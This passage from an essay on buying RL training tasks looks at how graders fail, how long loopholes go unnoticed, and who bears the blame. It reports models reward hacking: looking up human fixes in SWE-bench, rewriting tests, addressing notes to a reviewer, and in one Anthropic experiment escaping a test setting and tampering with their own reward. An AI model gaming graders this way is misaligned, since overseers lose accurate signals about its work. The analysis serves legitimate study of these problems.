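A grader can also work well for years and then fail because models have become skilled enough to exploit it. Exploiting a flaw can require knowing how a testing tool works, noticing that a file is readable, or writing text that misleads a judging model. If a weaker model can't do this, testing with it won't expose the flaw, however many attempts it makes.

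Greater ability doesn't always make hacking more likely, though. If a stronger model solves a task honestly in 90% of its attempts, an exploit scores barely above the group's average, so training reinforces it only weakly. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with models two and four times as large and found about the same rise in incorrect credits. The danger is greatest when a lab gives the stronger model harder tasks, which the lab must do for the model to keep learning. Harder tasks in a reused website copy carry a similar risk.

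SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of 500 bug-fixing tasks, shows how long such flaws can last. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with the makers of the original SWE-bench and described the tasks as "verified to be non-problematic". Three software engineers had independently reviewed each one.

Each task gives the model a copy of a software project from before a certain bug was fixed. In early September 2025, about 13 months after the tasks became public, Jacob Kahn of Meta's research lab FAIR wrote on GitHub that his group had found "multiple loopholes" (The Star, *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn*, 2025). Some copies still contained the project's later history, including the human fix, and some models had looked it up.

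People who identified themselves as SWE-bench team members said on Hacker News that they had believed their code removed this history. One wrote that the flaw had escaped notice partly because "it only seems to affect more recent models", and suggested that those models might have learned reward hacking in training. The team members said that the flaw affected a small fraction of runs and that they had fixed it. Another commenter objected that the team had done only a quick search, so the fraction is uncertain.

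In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) published a check of how often submitted fixes matched the human fix exactly. The average was 6.7%, or about 34 of the 500 tasks, and the highest rate was 13%, apart from one submission with a faulty upload. These low rates are good evidence against wholesale copying, but the check would miss a model that looked up the answer and reworded it.

Fixing the official version doesn't fix every copy. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the institute itself removes the later history before running the tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does the same for the successor collection SWE-bench Pro and also blocks most network access. Similarly, a vendor's correction to a purchased task doesn't fix variants the lab has already made.

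Rejected successes took even longer to find. In February 2026, 18 months after the release, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws, mostly tests that required details the prompt didn't mention. These roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole collection. The audit didn't cover the 362 tasks outside its sample.

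These flaws were easier to overlook while models were weak. A model that solves 40% of the tasks fails 300 of them. Even if it fails all 82 flawed ones, they make up only 27% of its failures, and researchers will assume that the model isn't good enough yet. By early 2026 the best model solved 80.9% and failed only about 96 tasks, so the flawed ones could account for most of its failures. The true share was smaller, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For at least one of them, the model had memorized a detail of the published fix.

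A month later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified grader. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many of these PRs (proposed changes to a project). Maintainers can reject a patch for its style as well as for a mistake, so not every rejection means that the grader accepted wrong work.

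OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Human reviewers found that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. A model trained on those tasks could learn to exploit the weak tests. Stronger models are better at exploiting graders, but OpenAI adds that they also make flaws easier to detect, because they can inspect prompts, tests and attempts in more depth.

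The delays of 13 and 18 months can't be carried over directly to purchased tasks. Only the vendor and one lab examine an exclusive task, whereas many outsiders run and study a public benchmark, so the delay would be longer. But labs train on purchased tasks, which they aren't supposed to do with benchmarks, and training could make a rare exploit common enough to notice within weeks.

### Anthropic's backlog of flawed environments

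Deng and colleagues write that loopholes have reportedly begun to appear faster than they can be filtered or repaired. Their source is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August after its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic writes that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide on every environment that the automated review flagged, and staff could not keep up with the flaws.

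This was a shortage of capacity to review and repair, rather than a flaw that nobody could see. In a hypothetical case where 100 flags arrive each week and reviewers can settle 80, the backlog reaches 200 after ten weeks, and a new flag then waits two and a half weeks for a decision. The delay grows even though the detector works as well as before.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It put them back only after repair. Leading labs rarely release such figures, and this one covers environments that were already in use. But it doesn't separate minor faults from serious ones, or purchased environments from those Anthropic built. Anthropic also admits that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left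 flawed environments in training for longer.

The delay in detecting these defects varied considerably between two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack its rewards until late in training. In February 2026, it caught a problem in the training of Mythos Preview early enough to discard only three days of work. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier version of the model, changed the environments and resumed training.

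Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real, hackable environments to find out what such flaws could do if nobody removed them. In simulations, this model broke out of its test setting, attacked simulated computer systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. The experiment was deliberately extreme, since a normal training mix contains mostly sound environments, but it suggests that the harm from finding flaws late can go well beyond wasted computing. In September, Anthropic repeated its warning that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

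### Slow experience goods

Training tasks could still be experience goods that take a long time to judge, rather than credence goods, because somebody did find the flaw in most of these cases. *Minding the Data Quality Gap*, an essay on the market for training data, supports this view by arguing that the only definitive test of an environment is whether a model trained in it behaves well afterwards.

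The objection is correct for flaws that come to dominate a run while someone is watching. Anthropic noticed the notes to the reviewer, Froger and colleagues noticed the confused judge, and both could act on what they saw. For them, the robustness of those graders was an experience quality, and a short delay does little to change that.

But only a lab that trains for long enough will see a flaw that appears late in training. In the example with odds that grow by 10%, the exploit occurs in fewer than one attempt in 200 for a lab that stops at step 40, and the lab may never notice it. A lab that trains on the same task for 100 steps sees it in more than half of the attempts. Robustness is an experience quality for the second lab and quite possibly a credence quality for the first. The first lab may still discover the flaw years later if it reuses the task for a stronger model.

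A long delay also affects the seller. Suppose that a vendor delivers tasks once a quarter and that the lab traces a flaw after 13 months, the time it took for the loophole in SWE-bench Verified to become public. By then, the lab will have paid for four more deliveries without knowing about the flaw. The tracing lag, the number of sales periods between a delivery and when the lab traces its defect, is four. A vendor that expects to leave the business within a year has little to fear from such a discovery.

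The comparison with wine also assumes that the buyer knows which bottle was bad. In the Mythos Preview run, the notes to the reviewer appeared in tasks that had nothing to do with reviewers, because the habit had spread from environments whose prompts included one. Anthropic traced the habit to its source through the word "reviewer". If a model learns to write sloppy tests, the lab has no such clue, and the task responsible may have come from a different seller than the one it suspects.

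## Defects blamed on the training recipe

A lab that can't tell which seller's task caused a bad training result may not suspect a task at all. Arguably, this is reasonable and protects careless vendors. A bad result has several possible causes, and a flawed task does harm only in combination with a training recipe, so changing the recipe can remove the harm. To tell whether the task or the recipe is at fault, the lab has to train the model again several times, which may cost more than the tasks did. If all this is true, a sensible lab will often adjust its recipe and never learn that it bought a bad grader.

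Nobody has published how often defects in purchased tasks are blamed on the training recipe. The evidence consists of experiments with planted flaws, one lab's account of its own mistake, and arithmetic.

### What else could have gone wrong

A large model changes almost daily while a lab is developing it. Niederman and colleagues describe how researchers apply different training methods to it, sometimes in parallel, and then merge the resulting weights. If the model's score drops on Thursday, the cause could be a new delivery of tasks or any other change made on Wednesday.

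Seemingly trivial changes to the recipe can also have large effects. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to compare recipes, mostly on maths problems. In most training systems, one program generates the rollouts and another updates the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's last layer more precisely, the pass rate at which training was projected to level off rose from 52% to 61%. Without this fix, a lab's model would learn too little from good tasks, and the lab could not discover by inspecting the tasks that rounding errors were the cause. Experiences like this give researchers good reason to suspect the recipe first.

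Buyers have less reason to blame the training recipe when the model has learned a specific trick, such as rewriting the tests meant to check its work, because rounding errors don't produce that kind of behavior.

### The same loophole under different recipes

The SimHack experiments provide the best evidence that task and recipe cause harm together. Deng and colleagues trained two small open models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on practice problems from the programming website LeetCode. The data cover 325 training runs, 33 recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts.

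Deng and colleagues deliberately left one of two loopholes in the grader. In 305 runs, they told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its program, but didn't show it the function. The model could write its own run_tests() and got full reward if its program passed either the real tests or its own. The other 20 runs used the loophole described earlier, in which passing a few visible example tests was enough.

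With the same loophole and starting model, the onset of hacking, again defined as the point where half of the rollouts hack, varied widely with the recipe. Using more rollouts per problem could make hacking start earlier, because the model had more chances to find a rare exploit. Putting easy problems first, a common choice, could also make it start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hack. They also designed four problem orders to delay hacking, and the onset came 96.6% later on average under these than under four ordinary orders.

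One recipe used less than half the usual learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. Five runs of this recipe predicted the typical onset of five others with no error, probably because no run reached the threshold and Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset in that case. One lab could therefore train on these problems and find nothing wrong, while another lab with the same problems and the same starting model could end up with a model that mostly cheats.

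Repeated runs of one recipe also differed. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times and used five of the runs to predict the median onset of hacking in the other five. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, and by 45% for the worst recipe. If hacking typically takes over at step 100, an estimate from five full training runs could easily be step 76 or step 124.

These models were small, and every problem had the loophole. A purchased set of tasks might have a loophole in only one task out of fifty, and the training recipe could matter more or less in that case.

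Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. The company, which sells tools for training models, had a model with one billion parameters write short texts that met certain constraints, and secretly rewarded it for using the word "silver". When the model had to meet every constraint at once, which it almost never managed, half of its texts contained "silver" by step 38. When it earned partial credit for each of seven constraints, this took until step 77, because the model could still gain by doing the task properly. Telling the model not to write about metals made it reach the halfway mark sooner, at step 41 instead of step 64. Prime Intellect gives one figure per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

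How much a model learns to exploit flawed tasks also depends on the starting model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI found it harder than expected to make Qwen 3 models hack through reinforcement learning, and suspects that these models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. The GPT-OSS models did so much more readily when trained on examples. Two labs that buy the same flawed tasks may therefore see very different amounts of hacking.

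### How much identical runs differ

Bad luck is a plausible explanation for a failed run only if identical runs can turn out differently. Studies from 2026 disagree about how much the results of identical runs vary, largely because they measure different things.

Average test scores are fairly stable across repeated training runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on coding tasks three times in each of three settings. The standard deviation was at most about half a percentage point for a 32-billion-parameter model and between 0.7 and 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter one, and the settings ranked in the same order every time. *InftyThink+* (2026) also trained a model three times identically, and the runs fluctuated differently from step to step but ended at similar scores. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs differed by about 1.6 points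 on one group of tests and 2 points on another. Much of this difference came from the tests, since two evaluations of the same trained model differed by up to 3.7 points on most benchmarks.

Particular behaviours are less stable. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, with three runs of each. On one measure of behaviour, the three accuracy runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the direction of the effect depended on chance. The runs differed from each other by more than the two rewards did. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training variation was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote, but it fine-tuned a model on examples, so it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning.

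The onset of a hack may be especially sensitive to luck because the model can't start learning an exploit until it stumbles on it, which is a rare event. Most of the runs by Deng and colleagues had 256 rollouts per step. If the model stumbles on an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, about one run in ten of that size will contain the first exploit within four steps, and another one in ten will still not contain it after 90.

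Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a ten-point drop in an average score, but it could well explain why a model exploits a flaw in the grader in one run and not in the next. A lab that repeats a run and sees no hacking may dismiss the first result as a fluke, even though the grader still has the flaw.

### A failed run with five vendors

Suppose that a lab changes its training recipe, adds a batch of tasks from each of five vendors, and gets a worse model. From past experience, its researchers give relative odds of 20 to the recipe change, 15 to bad luck and 3 to each batch, for a total of 50. Assume for simplicity that exactly one of these causes is responsible.

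| Suspect | At the start | After ruling out bad luck | After also ruling out the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe change | 40% | 57% | – |
| Bad luck | 30% | – | – |
| Each vendor's batch | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| Any of the five batches | 30% | 43% | 100% |

The recipe is the most likely cause, with a probability of 40%. There is a 30% chance that one of the batches is at fault, but no single vendor has more than a 6% chance of being responsible, so the researchers would be right to check the recipe before any one vendor. Even if they had ruled out both bad luck and the recipe, there would still be an 80% chance that the likeliest vendor was not at fault.

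The lab can test the five batches by leaving out each in turn. Doing this three times per batch takes 15 runs, and the lab needs three more with all five batches for comparison. The cost of these 18 runs depends on the cost of computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculate a cost of $480 per task per run, based on 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) each at $15 per million tokens. Mechanize estimates $2,400 for a task's whole life, which is the cost of five such uses.

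If each batch has 500 tasks at $1,000 each, the lab paid $2.5 million for all five. One run on all 2,500 tasks costs $1.2 million, and one without a batch costs $960,000, so the 18 runs cost $18 million, about seven times as much as the tasks. The run costs are based on a figure from Erdil and colleagues, who sell tasks and were arguing that labs should pay more for them. They used a public price that may be well above a lab's own costs. Even at a seventh of their figure, the tests would cost as much as the tasks. The tests would be clearly cheaper only for the rare tasks that sell at $20,000.

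The tests are worth running if they save more than they cost, whatever the lab has already paid for the tasks. Since a batch is at fault only 30% of the time, finding the bad one would have to be worth $60 million to justify spending $18 million at the start. Finding a flaw that spoils a flagship model might be worth that much, but finding a batch with minor flaws would not. A leading lab could afford the tests, since Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. But processors running the tests can't be used to train the next model.

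Three repeats may also be too few. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.8 points. A batch would have to lower the model's score by roughly 1.6 points for the lab to distinguish its effect from noise. To detect a half-point drop equally well, the lab would need 32 runs with the batch and 32 without it.

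Shorter runs are cheaper but can miss a defective batch. If they stop before the exploit has become common, the model will look much the same with and without the bad tasks. Khatri and colleagues met a similar problem with training recipes. Some design choices became unstable beyond 4,000 GPU-hours, so they screened choices in runs up to that length and then used 16,000 GPU-hours for each run that left out one component. They could predict the pass rate later in a stable run from its early part, but that prediction would not help a lab detect reward hacking, which raises the pass rate.

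A lab can use less compute than it would by leaving out each batch in turn. It can leave out two or three batches at once and narrow down the suspects, though each round then has to wait for the one before. It can also experiment on a smaller model. SimHack is a simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to ten runs of their smaller model, which took about 133 GPU-hours in total. It predicted the median onset in the larger model with an average error of 11.3%, half the error of an estimate from five real runs, which would have taken about 245 GPU-hours for every recipe. It also ranks problems by how strongly a rewarded hack on one of them encourages hacking on the others. The top-ranked problem involved colouring a grid, and the model had returned memorized answers for three grid sizes and zero for all the rest. A lab could use such a ranking to choose a handful of tasks to inspect first.

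But the simulator needs rollouts already labelled as hacks, so it helps a lab that knows the trick and wants to find where it came from. Reading rollouts can reveal an unknown trick. Auriel W recommends building a classification of failures this way, so that researchers can tell the model's mistakes from the environment's. A lab needs expensive comparisons only when the score has dropped and the rollouts contain no clue to the cause.

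Undoing the recipe change is the easiest step and also the most likely to hide a flawed task. If the model then recovers, the lab will stop investigating. But in the SimHack experiments, a lower learning rate probably held hacking below the threshold without closing the loophole. A lab that compares recipes learns which change removes the symptom, but that change may leave the flaw in place.

### OpenAI's goblins

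OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare public account of how a lab traced a model's habit to a reward. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed some "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked colleagues to check those two words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

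A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned such creatures even more often, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with those words.

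The habit had also spread beyond that personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which rewarded outputs become training examples and strengthen the habit.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested it. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them. It published its account on 29 April, more than five months after the first check.

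The faulty reward was OpenAI's own, so the case is not evidence against vendors, but it does show that tracing a defect can be slow even in good conditions. OpenAI had full access to the reward, could search for an unusual word, and could sort its traffic by personality. Its account describes comparisons of existing outputs and no repeated training runs, so the search probably took much less work than testing five batches. Yet about four months passed between the first check and the end of the Nerdy personality. A vendor with quarterly deliveries would have sold at least one more batch in that time. The delay was partly due to low priority, because a few mentions of goblins seemed harmless. A lab would presumably move faster if its model were deleting customers' files.

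### Vendors blamed for the lab's mistakes

A lab can also make the opposite mistake and blame a vendor for a fault in its own recipe. The rounding errors that Khatri and colleagues corrected would make any vendor's tasks look less useful than they are. A lab may even create the problem while trying to improve a task. Prime Intellect added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver". The rule made the task harder to do honestly, and the model used "silver" even more. A lab that patched a purchased task this way and then saw more hacking could easily blame the vendor.

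Comparisons with too few runs also produce false accusations. Suppose all five batches are equally sound and leaving one out makes no difference. The lab trains once with all five batches and once with each batch left out. The six scores then differ only by chance, and the full set scores highest only one time in six. The other five times, at least one vendor's tasks appear to have made the model worse. If the lab blacklists vendors after a single round of tests, as some Chinese labs may have done, it will regularly punish honest ones.

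Leaving out the suspect batch also means that the model sees fewer tasks, in a different order and with a different mix of difficulty. In the SimHack experiments, order alone could shift the onset considerably. It would be fairer to replace the batch with the same number of tasks of similar difficulty from a source the lab trusts.

An accused vendor has difficulty defending itself because it doesn't know the training recipe, and a lab that keeps its training priorities confidential has reason not to share the rollouts. If an honest vendor can lose the account anyway, it has less reason to pay for careful review.

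### Joint production

Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, describe a similar problem among workers. Two men lift heavy cargo into trucks together. Anyone can count the cargo they load in a day, but the count doesn't show how much each man contributed. If one slacks off, both bear the loss. A training run resembles this, with the lab and its vendors as the team and the finished model as the cargo.

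Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed how to pay such a team. Suppose that each of five vendors can save $100,000 by skipping its review, and that each skipped review reduces the model's value by $150,000. All five reviews are worth doing, but if the value drops by $150,000, nobody knows which vendor skipped its review. To deter all five, the payment scheme therefore has to cut each vendor's payment by more than $100,000, or over $500,000 in total. If the vendors shared the model's value, their combined payments would fall by only $150,000. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the general proof that no way of dividing the full proceeds among the members can make the best level of effort an equilibrium.

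The remedy is to pay each member a fixed amount if the joint result reaches its target and nothing otherwise. In Holmstrom's account, a principal from outside the team keeps the unpaid money. The lab chooses the recipe and is therefore part of the team, even though it looks like the natural principal. In the example, it would lose $150,000 from a careless review and keep more than $500,000 in withheld payments. It could therefore profit from a bad result, and would have little reason to find out whether its own recipe had caused it. This is a problem for any warranty under shared responsibility.

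The version of the model in Border's notes also leaves out luck. The failed run above had a 30% chance of being due to bad luck, and in that case a scheme like this would penalize five careful vendors. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmstrom's remedy doesn't generally work when the members dislike risk, as a small vendor with one to three customers probably does. Rasmusen also studied a "massacre" contract, which punishes all the members but one when the result is poor.

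Better measurement would help with only some of this. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, a reply to Alchian and Demsetz, distinguishes contributions that are merely hard to measure from those that are impossible to separate because the inputs reinforce each other. Suppose a flawed grader costs the lab $1 million under an aggressive recipe and nothing under a cautious one, while a sound grader costs nothing under either. Repairing the grader or switching to the cautious recipe would each save the full $1 million, so by that measure the vendor and the lab are each responsible for 100% of the loss. More training runs could confirm these figures but would not show how to divide the loss between the vendor and the lab.

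Alchian and Demsetz proposed solving this problem by measuring what each team member puts in. For training tasks, this means examining the grader instead of the damaged model. A grader that gives full marks to wrong work is defective under any learning rate, and a single accepted wrong answer is enough to prove the defect. The lab can then hold the vendor responsible for the flaw, though they still have to negotiate how much of the $1 million the vendor should pay.

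## Defects that are never found, and whether they matter

To prove that a grader is defective, somebody has to find a wrong answer that it accepts and recognize that the answer is wrong. Some defects will never be found this way, and nobody can count them, so the evidence about them comes from a mathematical proof, experiments in which researchers broke graders on purpose, and one lab's account of its own training.

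### Four ways a defect stays hidden

Some defects can't be detected from the data a lab has, even if it has the rubric, the scores and every rollout, because all of it is equally consistent with the grader being right. If a rubric for tax advice approves a deduction that the tax office would refuse, someone who doesn't know the tax rules won't find the error by rereading the rubric and the scores.

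Other defects could be detected, but nobody notices them. Any programmer who opened a passing rollout of the calendar task could see the trick with the 28s, but perhaps nobody opens one. The loophole in SWE-bench Verified went unreported for about 13 months, although anyone could inspect the tasks.

A lab can also notice the effect of a defect without tracing it to a task. In the failed run with five vendors, undoing the recipe change might make the problem disappear, and the lab might then stop looking for the cause.

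Even a lab that finds the flawed task may not know who sold it. If the lab turned purchased tasks into several variants without recording which original each came from, it can repair the flawed variant but can't complain to the vendor. It also can't be sure the vendor was at fault, because its own rewriting could have introduced the flaw.

A vendor that skimps on review faces no consequences in any of these cases. Its risk depends on the tracing probability, the chance that the lab both notices a careless delivery and links it to the right vendor. No lab publishes real figures for this, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the lab knows enough to recognize the flaw 60% of the time, somebody then notices it half the time, the lab traces 40% of what it notices to a task, and it knows the vendor for 90% of those tasks. The tracing probability is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 11%. Perfect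 records of who sold each task would raise it only to 12%, while tracing effects to tasks twice as often would double it.

### One prompt and two accepted answers

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a defect can be undetectable even from a complete record of training. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on tasks with automatic graders.) The record includes every prompt, rollout and score, as well as the model's weights throughout training, but its only information about correctness comes from the grader.

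The calendar task shows how the proof works. Suppose the model finds two patches that pass. One returns the last day of the shorter month, and the other reduces every day above 28 to 28. A grader that accepts both is compatible with four accounts of the truth.

| Account | Last-day patch | 28s patch | Does the grader accept wrong work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patches are right | right | right | no |
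| Only the last-day patch is right | right | wrong | yes |
| Only the 28s patch is right | wrong | right | yes |
| Neither patch is right | wrong | wrong | yes |

A billing company might want every due date to fall on the 28th or earlier, in which case the 28s patch would be right and the last-day patch wrong. Which patch is correct depends on what the customer wants, but the grader's scores are the same either way.

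Suppose two labs run the same training with the same starting model and random draws. Both patches are right for one lab's customers, but only the last-day patch is right for the other's. The models start out identical, so they produce the same rollouts at the first step. The grader only runs its tests, so it gives these rollouts the same scores, and the training software makes the same update. This repeats at every step, so the two labs' models and records still match after 1,000 steps.

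A monitor is any program that reads the record and raises an alarm if it detects that the grader accepts wrong work. Since the records are identical, a monitor that makes no random choices gives the same result in both labs. An alarm would be false in the lab where both patches are right, and silence would miss the defect in the other. Adding random choices doesn't help, because the alarm rate is still the same in both labs. A monitor that catches 90% of such defects would also raise a false alarm in 90% of the matching cases where both patches are right.

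Even if the monitor is told that exactly one of the two patches is wrong, it can't identify which, because the record is the same whichever one is wrong. Any method it uses will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. For the same reason, the lab can't rely on adjusting the training to suppress the wrong patch. Making the 28s patch rarer helps if that patch is wrong but does harm if it is right. Moya and colleagues show that this limit also applies to the common safeguard of restricting how far training can move the model.

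The reward can rise as the work gets worse. In an example in the same paper, the model chooses between a right answer, a wrong answer that the grader accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects. Training increases the ratio of the more common accepted answer to the less common one. If the model writes the 28s patch in 30% of its attempts and the last-day patch in 20%, the ratio of 28s patches to last-day patches grows while the pass rate climbs from 50%. Moya and colleagues also ran simulations in which wrong answers initially made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the accepted ones. The reward rose in all three cases, but correctness improved at 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

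The proof assumes that the grader and the prompts stay the same throughout training. A lab could add a test for 31 March halfway through, but whoever wrote it would have to know that April has 30 days. The proof also assumes that the grader never rejects correct work, though many real graders do. Dropping this assumption wouldn't help the monitor, since it only adds more explanations that fit the record.

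The proof's most important assumption is that nobody uses knowledge from outside the training record. An engineer who reads the patch and knows the calendar uses such knowledge, as does a lab that has learned from other tasks which patterns usually mean cheating. Monitors can therefore work well in practice, and the proof shows only that the training record alone can't guarantee that they will.

### What an audit adds

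Moya and colleagues use "audit" to mean a check that reveals whether one accepted answer is correct. If an audit finds that the 28s patch is wrong, only two of the four accounts in the table remain. With ten accepted answers there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible accounts, and each audit halves the number. A person who understands why one answer is wrong can often dismiss many similar ones at once, so a lab may rule out more than half of the remaining accounts with one real audit.

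Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct training while it runs. Ordinary training changes the weights in the direction that raises the pass rate. The correction starts with the direction that would make the audited wrong answers rarer, removes any part that would change the pass rate, and adds the rest to the update. It therefore doesn't affect how fast the pass rate grows at that moment. If the grader rejects no correct work, the pass rate is the combined probability of right answers and accepted errors, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to right answers.

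The guarantee holds only if the audits cover every accepted error the model produces, or at least discourage these errors overall, and if the correction is stronger than the reward's push towards them. If the grader rejects some correct work, the model can become less accurate overall even as accepted errors become rarer.

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small open model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the grader would accept and 40% answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers to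 test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

These results are impressive, but the errors were easy to find because half of the accepted answers in the starting mixture were wrong. An audit of ten random answers would find at least one error more than 99.9% of the time. Random audits would be far less likely to catch rare errors, and people read rollouts slowly.

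An AI model could do this much faster, but it adds information only where its mistakes differ from the grader's. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. If a lab uses one language model to audit another's grading, the auditor may well make the same mistakes.

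### The case for ignoring unnoticed defects

Perhaps a defect that nobody notices isn't worth finding. If the flaw in the calendar grader never shows up in an evaluation and no customer complains, the lab has lost nothing it cares about, and a reviewer's fee would be wasted. Research on grader errors supports this objection.

Some of the best evidence that hidden defects can do little harm comes from ordinary mistakes in test suites rather than artificial noise. In a study by Zhang that Gupta and Joshi summarize, leaky tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points. The wrong programs that the trained model wrote seem to have been ones it already wrote before training.

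Some grading errors are plausibly harmless. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.8, but right answers still earn more, so training moves in the same direction with about 80% of the strength. The direction reverses only if the two error rates add up to more than 100%.

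Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* by training Qwen3 8B, an open model, on 374 short Python problems. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for some groups of rollouts, so that passes counted as failures and failures as passes. This reverses every advantage in those groups. When it happens to 20% of groups, the wrong updates cancel some of the right ones, leaving 60% of the original training signal on average. At that rate, the model's score stayed within one point of the 89.0 it reached with a sound grader. It lost two points at 30% and dropped substantially only at 40% and above.

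All three work at Handshake AI, one of the data firms that now sell environments, so the title's conclusion is convenient for their employer. But they are careful about its limits. At 20% noise, their 95% confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points. They also drew the errors afresh each time the model was given a problem, and they say this doesn't represent a grader with persistent blind spots. A purchased grader that lacks a necessary test has a persistent blind spot, because the same test is missing every time it grades the problem.

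Even random errors do more harm in some settings than in others. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual rollouts instead of whole groups, 10% noise lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B tolerated wrong rewards on 40% of maths questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In another study, on code, random errors left a difference of only 0.3 between the average rewards for right and wrong answers. The model scored 20.8 with a sound grader, 16.0 when most of the errors were right answers marked wrong, and 14.6 when most were wrong answers marked right.

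### Errors that a model can learn

How often an error occurs matters less than whether the model can learn to cause it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. They call it systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the answer's format or a particular word. The model cannot make random errors more frequent, so their rate stays constant during training. A systematic error can become more frequent as the model learns what triggers it.

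Egashira and colleagues trained two open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one type of error at a time to an otherwise perfect grader. Moderate random noise slowed training but barely changed the final result. A grader that rejected correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, since the model first learned to avoid the format and then learned arithmetic.

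Graders that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. One accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, so almost every rollout earned full reward, the advantages vanished and learning stalled. Another accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and mostly continued to calculate properly, but it stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python" instead, the model began to write imitation Python code with an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

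| Model and task | Error in the grader | Score out of 100 | With a sound grader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Python | Reverses a whole group's results 30% of the time | 87.0 | 89.0 | Plesner and colleagues |
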